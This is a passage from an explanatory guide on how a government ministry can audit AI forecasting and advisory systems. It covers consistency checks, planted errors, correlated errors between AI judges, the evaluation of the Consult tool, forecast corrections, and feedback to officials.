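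If the supplier releases a new version during the live test, the auditor should score the two versions separately. Running the new version on questions that have already settled would be a backtest, which is open to leakage. Instead, she can ask the supplier to keep the old version available for a few months, and then she can give both versions the same open questions. If the supplier refuses, the new version needs its own live test, and the ministry should know this before it signs the contract.

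## Checks that can be made before any outcome is known

An auditor can find some errors while a live test is still running. If an AI system gives two answers that can't both be right, she can prove that it has made a mistake without waiting years for the accounts to close. She can also estimate how many mistakes the ministry's reviewers miss.

### Answers that contradict each other

In a consistency test, the tester asks a system related questions and checks whether the answers obey the rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. If the system gives a programme a 60% chance of overrunning its budget and, in a separate chat, a 60% chance of staying within it, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though the test can't identify which.

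The chance that two events both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one. If a programme has a 20% chance of going over budget, it can't have a 25% chance of both going over budget and finishing late. There is also a lower limit. If the chance of going over budget is 60% and the chance of finishing late is 70%, the chance of both must be at least 30%.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such tests for questions that nobody can yet answer. They gave 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 versions, to two OpenAI models. The table shows how often the models strongly violated four rules.

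| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, do so in the forecasts | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third rule covers quantities such as the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest, which can't be lower in 2032 than in 2028. Bayes' rule requires the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, to equal the chance of B multiplied by the chance of A if B happens. The last row looks worse partly because the scoring counted a gap of 4 percentage points as a strong violation of Bayes' rule but required 20 points for opposites.

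In a version of the rewording test, chance variation between answers explained less than a fifth of the strong violations. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the first rule fell to 2.9%, but those of the second rose to 17.3%. Suppliers could likewise train a system to pass tests they know about, so an auditor should keep some rules and questions private.

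### How far consistency goes with accuracy

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the method to ten rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* and asked whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. One of their measures of inconsistency is the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a system gives a 60% chance to an overrun and a 60% chance to no overrun, and will pay 60p for a £1 bet on each, meaning a bet that returns £1 if it wins. A gambler who sells it both bets collects £1.20 and pays out £1 whatever happens, for a guaranteed profit of 20p.

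Researchers tested forecasters built on eight language models, using questions that had since been resolved. The more inconsistent forecasters tended to have worse Brier scores. On questions from forecasting websites, the correlation was 0.62 or 0.85 (1 would be perfect), depending on the measure of inconsistency. On questions written from news articles, it was 0.49 or 0.66.

The rules differed greatly as guides to forecast accuracy. The best was a rule about conditional probabilities, under which the chance of a delay, multiplied by the chance of an overrun if there is a delay, must equal the chance of both. Its correlations with the Brier score ranged from 0.69 to 0.92. The rule about opposites, which a ministry would probably try first, had correlations of 0.60 and 0.67 on the first set of questions but −0.36 and −0.13 on the second.

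Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. Making a system more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate. For example, a forecaster who answers 50% to everything never contradicts herself about opposites or reworded questions, even if her forecasts are inaccurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules they had targeted, but didn't reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

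In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about share returns and found an even closer relation, with a correlation of 0.91 between the models' rankings by consistency and by accuracy. However, some models may have learned the returns in training, which would have made them look both consistent and accurate. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase inconsistency tenfold, so an auditor should use the prompts that officials actually write. She should also ask each question in a separate session, as Andrews and Sarkar did in their main test, because different officials will not share a chat.

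Researchers disagree about how serious a problem logical inconsistency still is. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes logical consistency as "already reliable and largely mature" in most of the models it tested. But Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found many contradictions in forecasts by GPT-5.1 with a search tool, and compared several ways of removing them. Having a language model with no special training for the task reconcile the forecasts removed every contradiction they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model they trained to weigh the reasoning behind related forecasts removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9%. Training for accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency, since in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) it reduced violations overall but made answers about an event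 and its opposite less consistent.

The ministry's 200 forecasts show the limit of these tests. The system gave 100 programmes a 20% chance of overrunning. If it had also given each an 80% chance of staying within budget, and predicted 20 overruns among the 100, its answers would all have been consistent. Yet 35 of the programmes overran. A consistency test can prove that a system has made an error, but a system can pass the test and still give inaccurate forecasts.

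### Planting errors to see who catches them

A seeded case is a case with a known answer that an auditor places among real ones to measure how often reviewers catch errors. Airports have used the method for more than twenty years. Software inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener presses a button if she sees it. The software then displays a message that the image was a test, and supervisors can calculate what share of such images she detects. Real bombs are so rare that the airport could hardly measure this any other way.

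A ministry could do the same with AI advice. Suppose the auditor plants 40 errors in a batch of cost estimates, and the reviewers catch 24 of them, or 60%. They also find 30 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, there were about 30/0.6 = 50, and they missed about 20. With only 40 planted errors, the detection rate could plausibly be from 45% to 74%, which implies about 41 to 67 real errors.

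Using planted errors to estimate how many real errors reviewers missed assumes that both are equally hard to find. Suppose an auditor planted 20 arithmetic slips and 20 missing costs, and the reviewers caught 18 of the slips and 6 of the missing costs. If they also found 30 real errors, made up of 18 slips and 12 missing costs, the better estimate is 18/0.9 + 12/0.3 = 60 real errors, of which they missed 30. The auditor should therefore plant the kinds of error that earlier audits found and calculate a detection rate for each kind.

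Reviewers should know that planted errors exist but not where they are. Someone outside the team must keep a list of the errors and restore the correct figures before anyone uses the advice. The auditor should also spread the errors over several months. People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, so a batch full of planted errors could make reviewers look more careful than they normally are.

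### Estimating missed errors from two reviews

The ministry can also estimate the number of missed errors without planting any, by having two people review the same advice independently. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, with 18 in common. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If she found 60% of all the errors, the total is about 40, since 24 is 60% of 40. The two reviewers found 36 different errors between them, so they missed about 4. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the number in common, here 30 × 24/18.

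Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch and count the marked fish in the next. The method works only if being in the first catch doesn't change a fish's chance of being in the second.

If the reviewers share a blind spot, this assumption fails and the estimated total is too low. Suppose 20 more of the estimates leave out the stronger electricity supply that new boilers need, and neither reviewer knows it is needed. The reviewers' counts stay the same, so the estimated total is still 40 errors. The true total is 60, and they have missed 24 instead of 4.

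The estimate can be too low even if both reviewers could find every error. Suppose there are 20 slips in arithmetic and 40 missing costs, and each reviewer finds 90% of the slips and 30% of the missing costs. Each will find about 30 errors, with about 20 in common, so the estimated total will be about 45 instead of 60. If one reviewer checks mainly arithmetic and the other mainly law, they will find few errors in common, and the estimate will be too high.

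### Using one AI model to check another

A second AI model could review thousands of estimates for very little money, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time.

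Suppose an AI system answers 100 such questions and gets 30 wrong. A second model approves any answer that matches its own, and it gets 20 of those 30 questions wrong too. If the two models give the same wrong answer at the average rate, the second model would approve 12 wrong answers, compared with about 7 if wrong answers matched only by chance. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges in this way overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

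Buying the second model from another supplier can reduce shared errors but does not eliminate them. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. An institution that chooses the two most accurate models it can find may therefore get two that make the same mistakes.

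These were older models, but a newer study found much the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, report that the errors of ten AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. With that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The errors of the most accurate judges were even more strongly correlated.

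Asking the same model again gives even weaker evidence. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small AI judges and found that the one that repeated its own ratings more often (97.3% of the time, against 92.3%) agreed less closely with human ratings.

A second model can still help catch slips, and the auditor can plant errors to measure how many it catches. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend estimating judges' accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples. If a model catches 95% of wrong totals but 10% of missing costs, the ministry can let it check the totals and keep people looking for missing costs.

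### Whether the sources exist and support the advice

Invented references are among the easiest errors to prove. In 2025 journalists found that a White House commission's report on children's health cited studies that did not exist, a typical fault of text written by language models. Later that year the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to partly refund the Australian government for a report that contained invented references. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists five occasions up to June 2026 on which AI errors embarrassed governments.

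A clerk can look up every reference in an AI-written briefing in an afternoon, and software can automate much of this. Checking whether each source supports the claim takes longer because someone has to read the source. An official could do this for a random sample of claims, plus every claim the main recommendation depends on.

The selection of sources is much harder to check. Suppose an AI system forecasts that a ministry's new school will cost 4% more than its budget, citing 12 earlier schools that went over by 4% on average. All 12 exist, and the system has quoted their costs correctly. But the ministry has built 60 such schools, and their average overrun was 13%. A reviewer who checks each reference will approve all of them. To find the fault, she has to start from the full list of schools and ask why the system left out the other 48.

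### Comparing Consult with human reviewers

Some advice can never be checked against an outcome. When a government asks the public about a proposal, it may receive tens of thousands of written answers, which officials sort by theme. No later event will reveal which theme an answer belonged to, so the only way to check an AI system that does this work is to compare its sorting with people's.

The UK government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult for this purpose and evaluated it on live consultations. The first evaluation, *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), used a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. Expert reviewers saw the themes Consult had assigned to each answer and corrected them where necessary. They left the themes unchanged for 60% of answers.

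The average F1 score was 0.76, where 1 means complete agreement. The score combines the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found with the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted. If Consult assigns theme A and the reviewer decides on A and C, the shares are 50% and 100%, and the F1 score is 0.67.

The corrections were systematic. On one question, reviewers removed theme A from 84 answers and added it to only 16, while they added theme B to 70 and removed it from 18. Consult had ranked A first with 318 mentions and B second with 277. After the corrections, B was first with 329 and A second with 250. Makinson and colleagues say that the top three themes "remain unchanged". The same three themes did stay on top, but the first two switched places.

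Consult also used the label "Other" only 47 times, compared with 793 for the reviewers. When reviewers added the label, they were replacing "No Reason Given" about a third of the time. So Consult had sometimes recorded people as giving no reason when, according to the reviewers, they had given one that wasn't on the list. Some of the reviewers' uses of "Other" were mistakes.

Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a later, larger evaluation for the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation on disability benefits. In it, 125 people carried out 87,738 reviews of answers.

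| Comparison | Answers with identical themes | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers with each other | 65% | 0.710 |
| Consult with one reviewer | 73% | 0.816 |

Incubator for AI concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process. The comparison doesn't establish this, because every reviewer started from Consult's themes. If Consult had assigned themes to 100 answers at random, and two hurried reviewers had each corrected a different 10, Consult would agree with each reviewer on 90 answers, while the reviewers would agree with each other on only 80. Consult's random themes would appear to match human judgement better than a second reviewer's do.

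Policy experts also commented on the themes between the two phases of the evaluation, which makes the rows in the table harder to compare. In the first phase, Consult's F1 score on answers from an organised campaign was 0.42 to 0.46, slightly below the 0.48 that reviewers scored against each other. Consult's score was about 0.86 in the second phase.

The choice of measure also affects how much better than people an AI appears to be. Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) reports that, in a review of the water industry, Consult agreed with human analysts 83% of the time, while two human teams agreed with each other 55% of the time. The government's own announcement, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, gives F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult and 0.74 for human reviewers, a much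 smaller advantage.

A fairer test would have two officials assign themes to a random sample of answers without seeing Consult's themes. The evaluators could then compare all three sets. DSIT's 2025 press release, *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, announced that Consult would soon handle major consultations without officials reviewing every answer, so the need for such a sample will grow.

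### Why a consistent lean is harder to find

In the benefits evaluation, Consult assigned about 18 fewer themes per 100 answers than the reviewers did. Reviewers added themes 19,047 times and removed them 6,498 times in 70,738 answers, and the pattern was similar for every question. The difference had little effect on the rankings, in which common themes moved by half a place on average.

The evaluators could see this lean only because the reviewers didn't share it. They also compared answers from people with and without a disability and found that reviewers changed about 27% in both groups. That is reassuring, but the rates would also match if reviewers and Consult misunderstood one group in the same way. The risk is real for some groups. According to Computer Weekly, the team behind a similar tool at the Department for Transport warned that language models may do worse on answers written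 in poor English or slang.

Cost estimates have the same problem. System B's estimates in the earlier example were 7% too low on average, but they don't contradict each other, and their sources may all be real. An auditor can't prove this bias from any single estimate, although she can prove that a single reference is invented.

An auditor can at least measure how much of such a lean review would leave uncorrected. She takes 200 cost estimates, lowers a random 100 of them by 7%, sends all 200 to the reviewers, and restores the original figures afterwards. If the reviewers raise the lowered estimates by 1 percentage point more, on average, than they raise the others, review removes about a seventh of the lean she added. If review corrected System B's real 7% lean to the same extent, the budget for a set of programmes costing £10 billion would still be about £600 million too low.

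## Returning audit results to users and correcting the advice

Once an audit has found an error, the ministry can correct the AI system's advice, change how far its officials rely on it, or do both. Each change needs its own test. The auditor tests a correction by scoring the corrected forecasts against new outcomes, whether or not any official read them. She has to observe how officials respond to both good and bad advice to find out whether they now rely on the system more sensibly.

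The two changes can also interfere with each other. Suppose the system's forecasts are 15 percentage points too low, and the ministry's software starts adding 15 points to each one. An official who has read the audit report, but doesn't know about the correction, adds another 15 herself. She then estimates a programme's risk at 50% when the true risk is 35%. The ministry can prevent this by labelling corrected forecasts and showing the original figure beside them.

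### Adding 15 points to each forecast

Among the ministry's 200 programmes, 35% of those rated at 20% overran their budgets, as did 55% of those rated at 40%. The obvious correction is to add 15 percentage points to every forecast. On the same data, this lowers the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.2375, which is better than the 0.2475 from forecasting 45% for every programme. The whole improvement comes from reducing calibration error from 0.0225 to zero; discrimination stays at 0.01.

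The auditor was bound to get that zero because she chose the 15 points to fit these outcomes. The same method could appear to improve a sound system. Suppose a system correctly gives 100 programmes a 20% risk and, by bad luck, 24 overrun. Adding 4 points to the forecasts improves the score on those programmes by 0.0016 but worsens next year's expected score by the same amount.

The correction therefore has to be tested on next year's forecasts. Adding 15 points should improve the score if the forecasts are really more than 7.5 points too low. With a smaller gap, it would overshoot by more than the original error. If programmes overrun independently, the 200 outcomes put the gap between about 8 and 22 points (95% confidence interval), so the correction will probably help. If the outcomes of every pair of programmes have a correlation of even 0.02, the range widens to about 0 to 30 points,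 and the case for the correction is much weaker.

Suppose the ministry saves both the original and the corrected forecasts for the next 200 programmes. Of the 100 rated at 20%, 29 overrun, as do 51 of the 100 rated at 40%. The original forecasts score 0.238 and the corrected ones 0.2305, so the correction helped. Adding 10 points to the original forecasts would have scored better still (0.228), and the two years together suggest adding 12 or 13.

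A fixed addition fails near the ends of the scale, where it would turn 90% into 105%. The auditor could double the odds instead. A 20% risk means odds of 1 to 4, which become 2 to 4, or 33%. A 40% risk becomes 57%, and a 90% risk becomes 95%.

### When a correction expires

If the supplier fixes the fault in a new version, the old correction makes the forecasts worse. Suppose the new version's 20% and 40% forecasts are both sound. They would score 0.20 uncorrected, but 0.2225 with 15 points added. A correction should therefore lapse whenever the supplier changes the model, or the ministry changes the prompt or the documents it provides.

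The ministry can decide what to do before outcomes are known by giving both versions the same open questions and comparing their answers. If the new version's forecasts average 15 points higher than the old one's, the supplier may well have removed the fault, and adding another 15 would be reckless. If the two versions give nearly the same answer to each question, the old correction is a reasonable stopgap until the auditor can score the new version.

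Corrections can also go out of date even if the model stays the same. A fall in steel prices might reduce overruns everywhere. The higher corrected forecasts might also lead officials to send in more cost controllers, who would reduce overruns and so make the correction look too large.

### What forecasters learn from feedback

Officials who adjust AI forecasts, or make their own, need feedback too. An official can learn almost nothing from one overrun, but if she is told that 35 out of 100 programmes given a 20% chance of overrunning did overrun, she knows to raise such estimates and roughly by how much.

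Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, compared these kinds of feedback. Participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Simple outcome feedback had very little effect. Calibration feedback improved participants' calibration and reduced their tendency to give probabilities that were too high. Discrimination feedback had little more effect than simple outcome feedback.

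Calibration improved all at once, between the second and third sessions. That looks more like a single adjustment, like adding 15 points, than a gradual gain in skill. People also began to use rounder numbers, and those who received feedback on calibration or discrimination used fewer different probabilities. A ministry should watch for this, because an official who rounds both 12% and 18% to 15% loses a distinction that may have been real.

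In a later experiment on stock prices, however, Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) found that calibration improved with every kind of feedback they tried, including simple outcomes. Forecasting skill improved only when participants saw outcomes in the same format as their forecasts, or received an overall score with detailed calibration results. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, also found that feedback on performance reduced overconfidence. The evidence favours sending officials a calibration table over a stream of individual results, though these experiments tested people's own forecasts and none involved AI advice.

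### Training and teams in the Good Judgment Project

The largest experiment on improving human forecasts took place in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, where five university-based groups competed to forecast world events. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to different kinds of training and teamwork, as Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*.

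Over two years, the volunteers forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Some received about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. Some worked alone, while others worked in teams, sharing information and criticising each other's reasoning. In the second year, the researchers put the 60 best forecasters from the first year, called superforecasters, into five teams of their own.

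The table gives Brier scores from the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 2, so the scores here are half of theirs.

| Forecasters | First week of the question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, with training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In a team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
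| In a team, with training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Training and teamwork improved both calibration and discrimination. Random assignment makes these results fairly convincing. The training took only 45 minutes, and its benefit lasted most of a year. The superforecasters' results are harder to interpret because the researchers chose them for their ability, and they also updated far more often, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. This design therefore can't isolate how much they gained from working together.

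The experiment also can't show the effect of scoring, because it had no unscored group for comparison. Every volunteer could see her own Brier score and a leader board. A ministry that copies only the leader board shouldn't expect the improvements in the table.

### Telling users how accurate the system is

Forecasters get feedback to improve their forecasts, but most officials only need to know how far to rely on someone else's. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested whether publishing an AI adviser's accuracy helps people judge how far to rely on it. They gave 545 people transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts, and the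 researchers told about half of the participants how many.

| AI adviser's accuracy | Switched to its guess, accuracy hidden | Switched to its guess, accuracy shown | Effect of advice on people's accuracy, hidden | Effect of advice on people's accuracy, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 5 points lower | 0.4 points higher |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 2 points lower | 2 points higher |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about 10 points higher | about 10 points higher |

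When the accuracy was hidden, people expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time on average, and they followed all three advisers about equally often, much like the students without feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Showing the accuracy therefore changed reliance on the best adviser little and reduced reliance on the other two.

With the worst adviser, people finished at almost the same accuracy whether the figure was hidden (26%) or shown (25%). Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure prevented the harm this adviser did, which is true if each group is compared with its own first guesses, but the group that didn't see the figure had started higher by chance. Disclosure most clearly improved final accuracy with the middle adviser, where people who saw the figure got 44% right and the others got 38%.

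People also made too little use of the best adviser. They could have been right 60% of the time by always following it, but even those who knew this were right only 46% of the time. They were about 60% confident in their own guesses, but only about 37% of those guesses were right. An official who learns the system's accuracy but not her own may make the same mistake, so the audit report should give her both figures, measured on the same kind of programme.

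An average also can't show which forecasts to doubt. A confidence score on each piece of advice might, if it is well calibrated. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people logic puzzles and advice with confidence scores. Well-calibrated scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%, and badly calibrated ones by only 2%. People tended to accept wrong advice given with high confidence and reject right advice given with low confidence. This is a good reason to correct the ministry's probabilities before trying to change how its officials use them, since officials can then take the numbers at face value.

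### Following advice more or less often without choosing better

Changing how a system presents its advice can raise accuracy even if users get no better at spotting errors. In an experiment on used-car prices, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) gave 240 people AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict on whether a price was reasonable. Others also saw an explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, or both.

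With the fullest display, people followed correct advice 77.4% of the time, up from 67.8% with the plain verdict, but they overrode wrong advice 35.4% of the time, down from 43.8%. Their overall accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9% because most of the advice was correct. They would have reached 75% by following it every time. If they had behaved the same way with a system that was right only a quarter of the time, the fullest display would have lowered their accuracy from about 50% to 46%.

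Mishra and colleagues arranged the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two separate verdicts agreed. People still treated agreement as confirmation. Showing people the verdicts reduced the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25% when the verdicts agreed, but made almost no difference when the verdicts conflicted.

Warnings can have the reverse effect. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways to make 400 people more careful with advice from a language model. One group saw a reminder to verify the information, another saw uncertain words highlighted, and a third received the reasoning without the final answer. The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer on difficult logic questions from a law school admission test.

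| Presentation | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice | Ratio reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| No final answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Only the reminder improved the ratio by a statistically significant amount, and it did not do so when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made, and each participant answered only two logic questions, so even that improvement may be due to chance. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they did so correctly.

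The ministry can use planted errors to find out which effect its own audit report has. Suppose reviewers accept 80% of sound estimates and 60% of planted errors before they read the report. If they accept 65% and 45% afterwards, the report has only made them more suspicious. If they accept 78% and 40%, they have become better at telling sound estimates from bad ones. Sending the report to a random half of the offices first would help rule out other causes.

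### Overreacting to errors

An audit report that lists a system's mistakes might lead officials to abandon it even when it performs better than they do. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied this reaction in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants chose whether to stake a reward on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

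In later experiments, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A ministry could therefore allow small adjustments, as long as it saves the original forecasts and checks whether the adjustments help.

People do not always overreact to an adviser's errors. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, most students still followed a chat adviser after seeing it get four out of four answers wrong. Errors may put people off a persuasive chat adviser less than a system that only gives forecasts, so findings about one kind of system may not apply to the other.

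Doctors showed both problems in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025). They diagnosed 30 cases with AI advice, saw the right answer after each one and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct AI diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% otherwise. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the wrong ones, compared with 8% otherwise. The study included only 20 doctors, and those with low trust may have differed in other ways, so low trust might not have caused all the extra rejections.

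Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI explain its advice only when a user's trust was low. In these cases, decisions by doctors and by lay people answering science questions became 10% to 19% more accurate. Showing explanations every time did not help as consistently and made the doctors less accurate overall. In a separate test, giving users reasons why the advice might be wrong reduced overreliance when their trust was high. These results are more encouraging than those of the other experiments, but users learned the outcome after every case, which isn't possible in a ministry that waits three years for final costs.

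### Who should carry out the audit and see the results

An internal auditor knows where the records are, can question the officials who made a decision and can score forecasts all year, but she may work for the person who bought the system. An outside auditor has less reason to protect the system. For example, university researchers found that Epic's first sepsis model performed worse than Epic had reported. But an outside auditor depends on the ministry for records and may visit only once.

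The ministry's own staff can keep the numbered records and calculate the scores, while an outsider checks that no forecasts are missing and uses the original accounts to determine the outcomes of a random sample again. The supplier should have no say in which forecasts count. Even an outsider will repeat the ministry's mistakes if they accept its list of outcomes.

Publishing the results lets other departments learn from them and makes it harder for the ministry to drop an embarrassing measure. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) says the benefit of open competition is that it shows which people, teams or algorithms are more accurate on which topics. The breakdown by topic matters to a department deciding whether to use a system for roads or for software.

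Publishing results may lead people who fear embarrassment to make vaguer forecasts or ask the system fewer questions. Some forecasts are also confidential. The Good Judgment Project's leader boards offer a partial solution. They showed scores only for the top 10% of forecasters in each group, though each person could also see her own. A ministry could publish results for each system and subject, and give officials their own scores privately.

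### Deciding in advance when to restrict the system

As with a live test, the ministry should decide what counts as failure before it sees the scores. It should also work out how often a good system would fail at the chosen threshold.

Suppose the ministry receives another 200 forecasts, 100 giving a 20% chance of overrun and 100 giving a 40% chance. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about 60 programmes should overrun, and the ministry agrees to restrict the system if 75 or more do. If programmes overrun independently, a well-calibrated system has about a 1% chance of failing this test, and a system whose forecasts are 15 points too low has about a 99% chance. If overruns have a correlation of 0.02 between programmes, the well-calibrated system's chance of failing rises to about 15%. That is too high for an automatic ban, but acceptable if the consequence is that officials must get a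 second opinion while the auditor investigates.

More frequent checks cause more false alarms. If the ministry applied nearly the same standard every quarter, it would restrict the system after 19 or more overruns in 50 programmes. Even with independent outcomes, a sound system would fail about 13% of these checks, and would fail at least one of the four checks in a year about 44% of the time.

The ministry also needs to know what would replace the system. If the analysts' own forecasts score 0.28 on the same programmes, going back to them would be worse than keeping a system that scores 0.26. If most of the error comes from digital programmes, as in the earlier example, the ministry can restrict the system's use there and keep using it for roads. The agreement should also state what evidence would justify lifting the restriction, since officials who stop using the system will not produce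 that evidence by themselves.

### Judging officials by results or by method

Results are harder to fake than good procedure. An official can complete every form, consult the base rate and still make poor forecasts year after year. But individual results depend heavily on luck. Suppose 20 equally skilled officials each look after ten programmes with a true overrun risk of 20%. About two officials will see no overruns, and two or three will see four or more. A manager who rewarded the first group and disciplined the second would be responding to chance.

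Good methods can also produce a bad score on a single question. In September 2011, the Good Judgment Project asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Its best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. Trained teams scored 0.72, worse than the 0.655 scored by untrained people working alone.

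The ministry could therefore judge officials on their method in any one year, for instance by checking whether they recorded their own forecast before seeing the system's. It could judge them on results once they have enough settled forecasts to distinguish skill from luck.

Managers must also treat a mistake the same way whether the official overrode the system or followed it. If officials are blamed when they override it and are wrong, but can blame the software when they follow it into the same loss, they will learn to follow it. The ministry would then lose the independent judgement that might have caught the system's error.

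### Stopping people from choosing easy questions

Any score gives people a reason to forecast things they already know. Suppose the office that runs the AI system adds 100 routine programmes, such as fixed-price stationery contracts, to the 200 in the audit. The system gives each a 2% risk, and two of them overrun. The overall Brier score drops from 0.26 to 0.18, although the forecasts for the original 200 are no better.

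Comparing the system with the base rate for each type of programme, rather than a single rate for all 300, removes this advantage. Anyone who knew that 2% of such contracts overrun would have scored the same on them as the system did, so the extra forecasts don't increase its lead over the base rate.

The Good Judgment Project faced the same problem, since its volunteers could choose which questions to answer. Mellers and colleagues therefore compared each person's score with other people's scores on the same question, so someone who answered only easy questions gained nothing unless she did better on them than others did. A ministry with one AI system can compare the system's scores with its analysts' scores if the analysts forecast the same programmes.

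An even simpler option is for the auditor to take the choice away from the forecasters by requiring a forecast for every programme above a certain budget. She can report separately on the largest programmes. If an office submits no forecast for one of them, she can enter the base rate instead and publish the number of missing forecasts, so that nobody gains by avoiding the hard cases.
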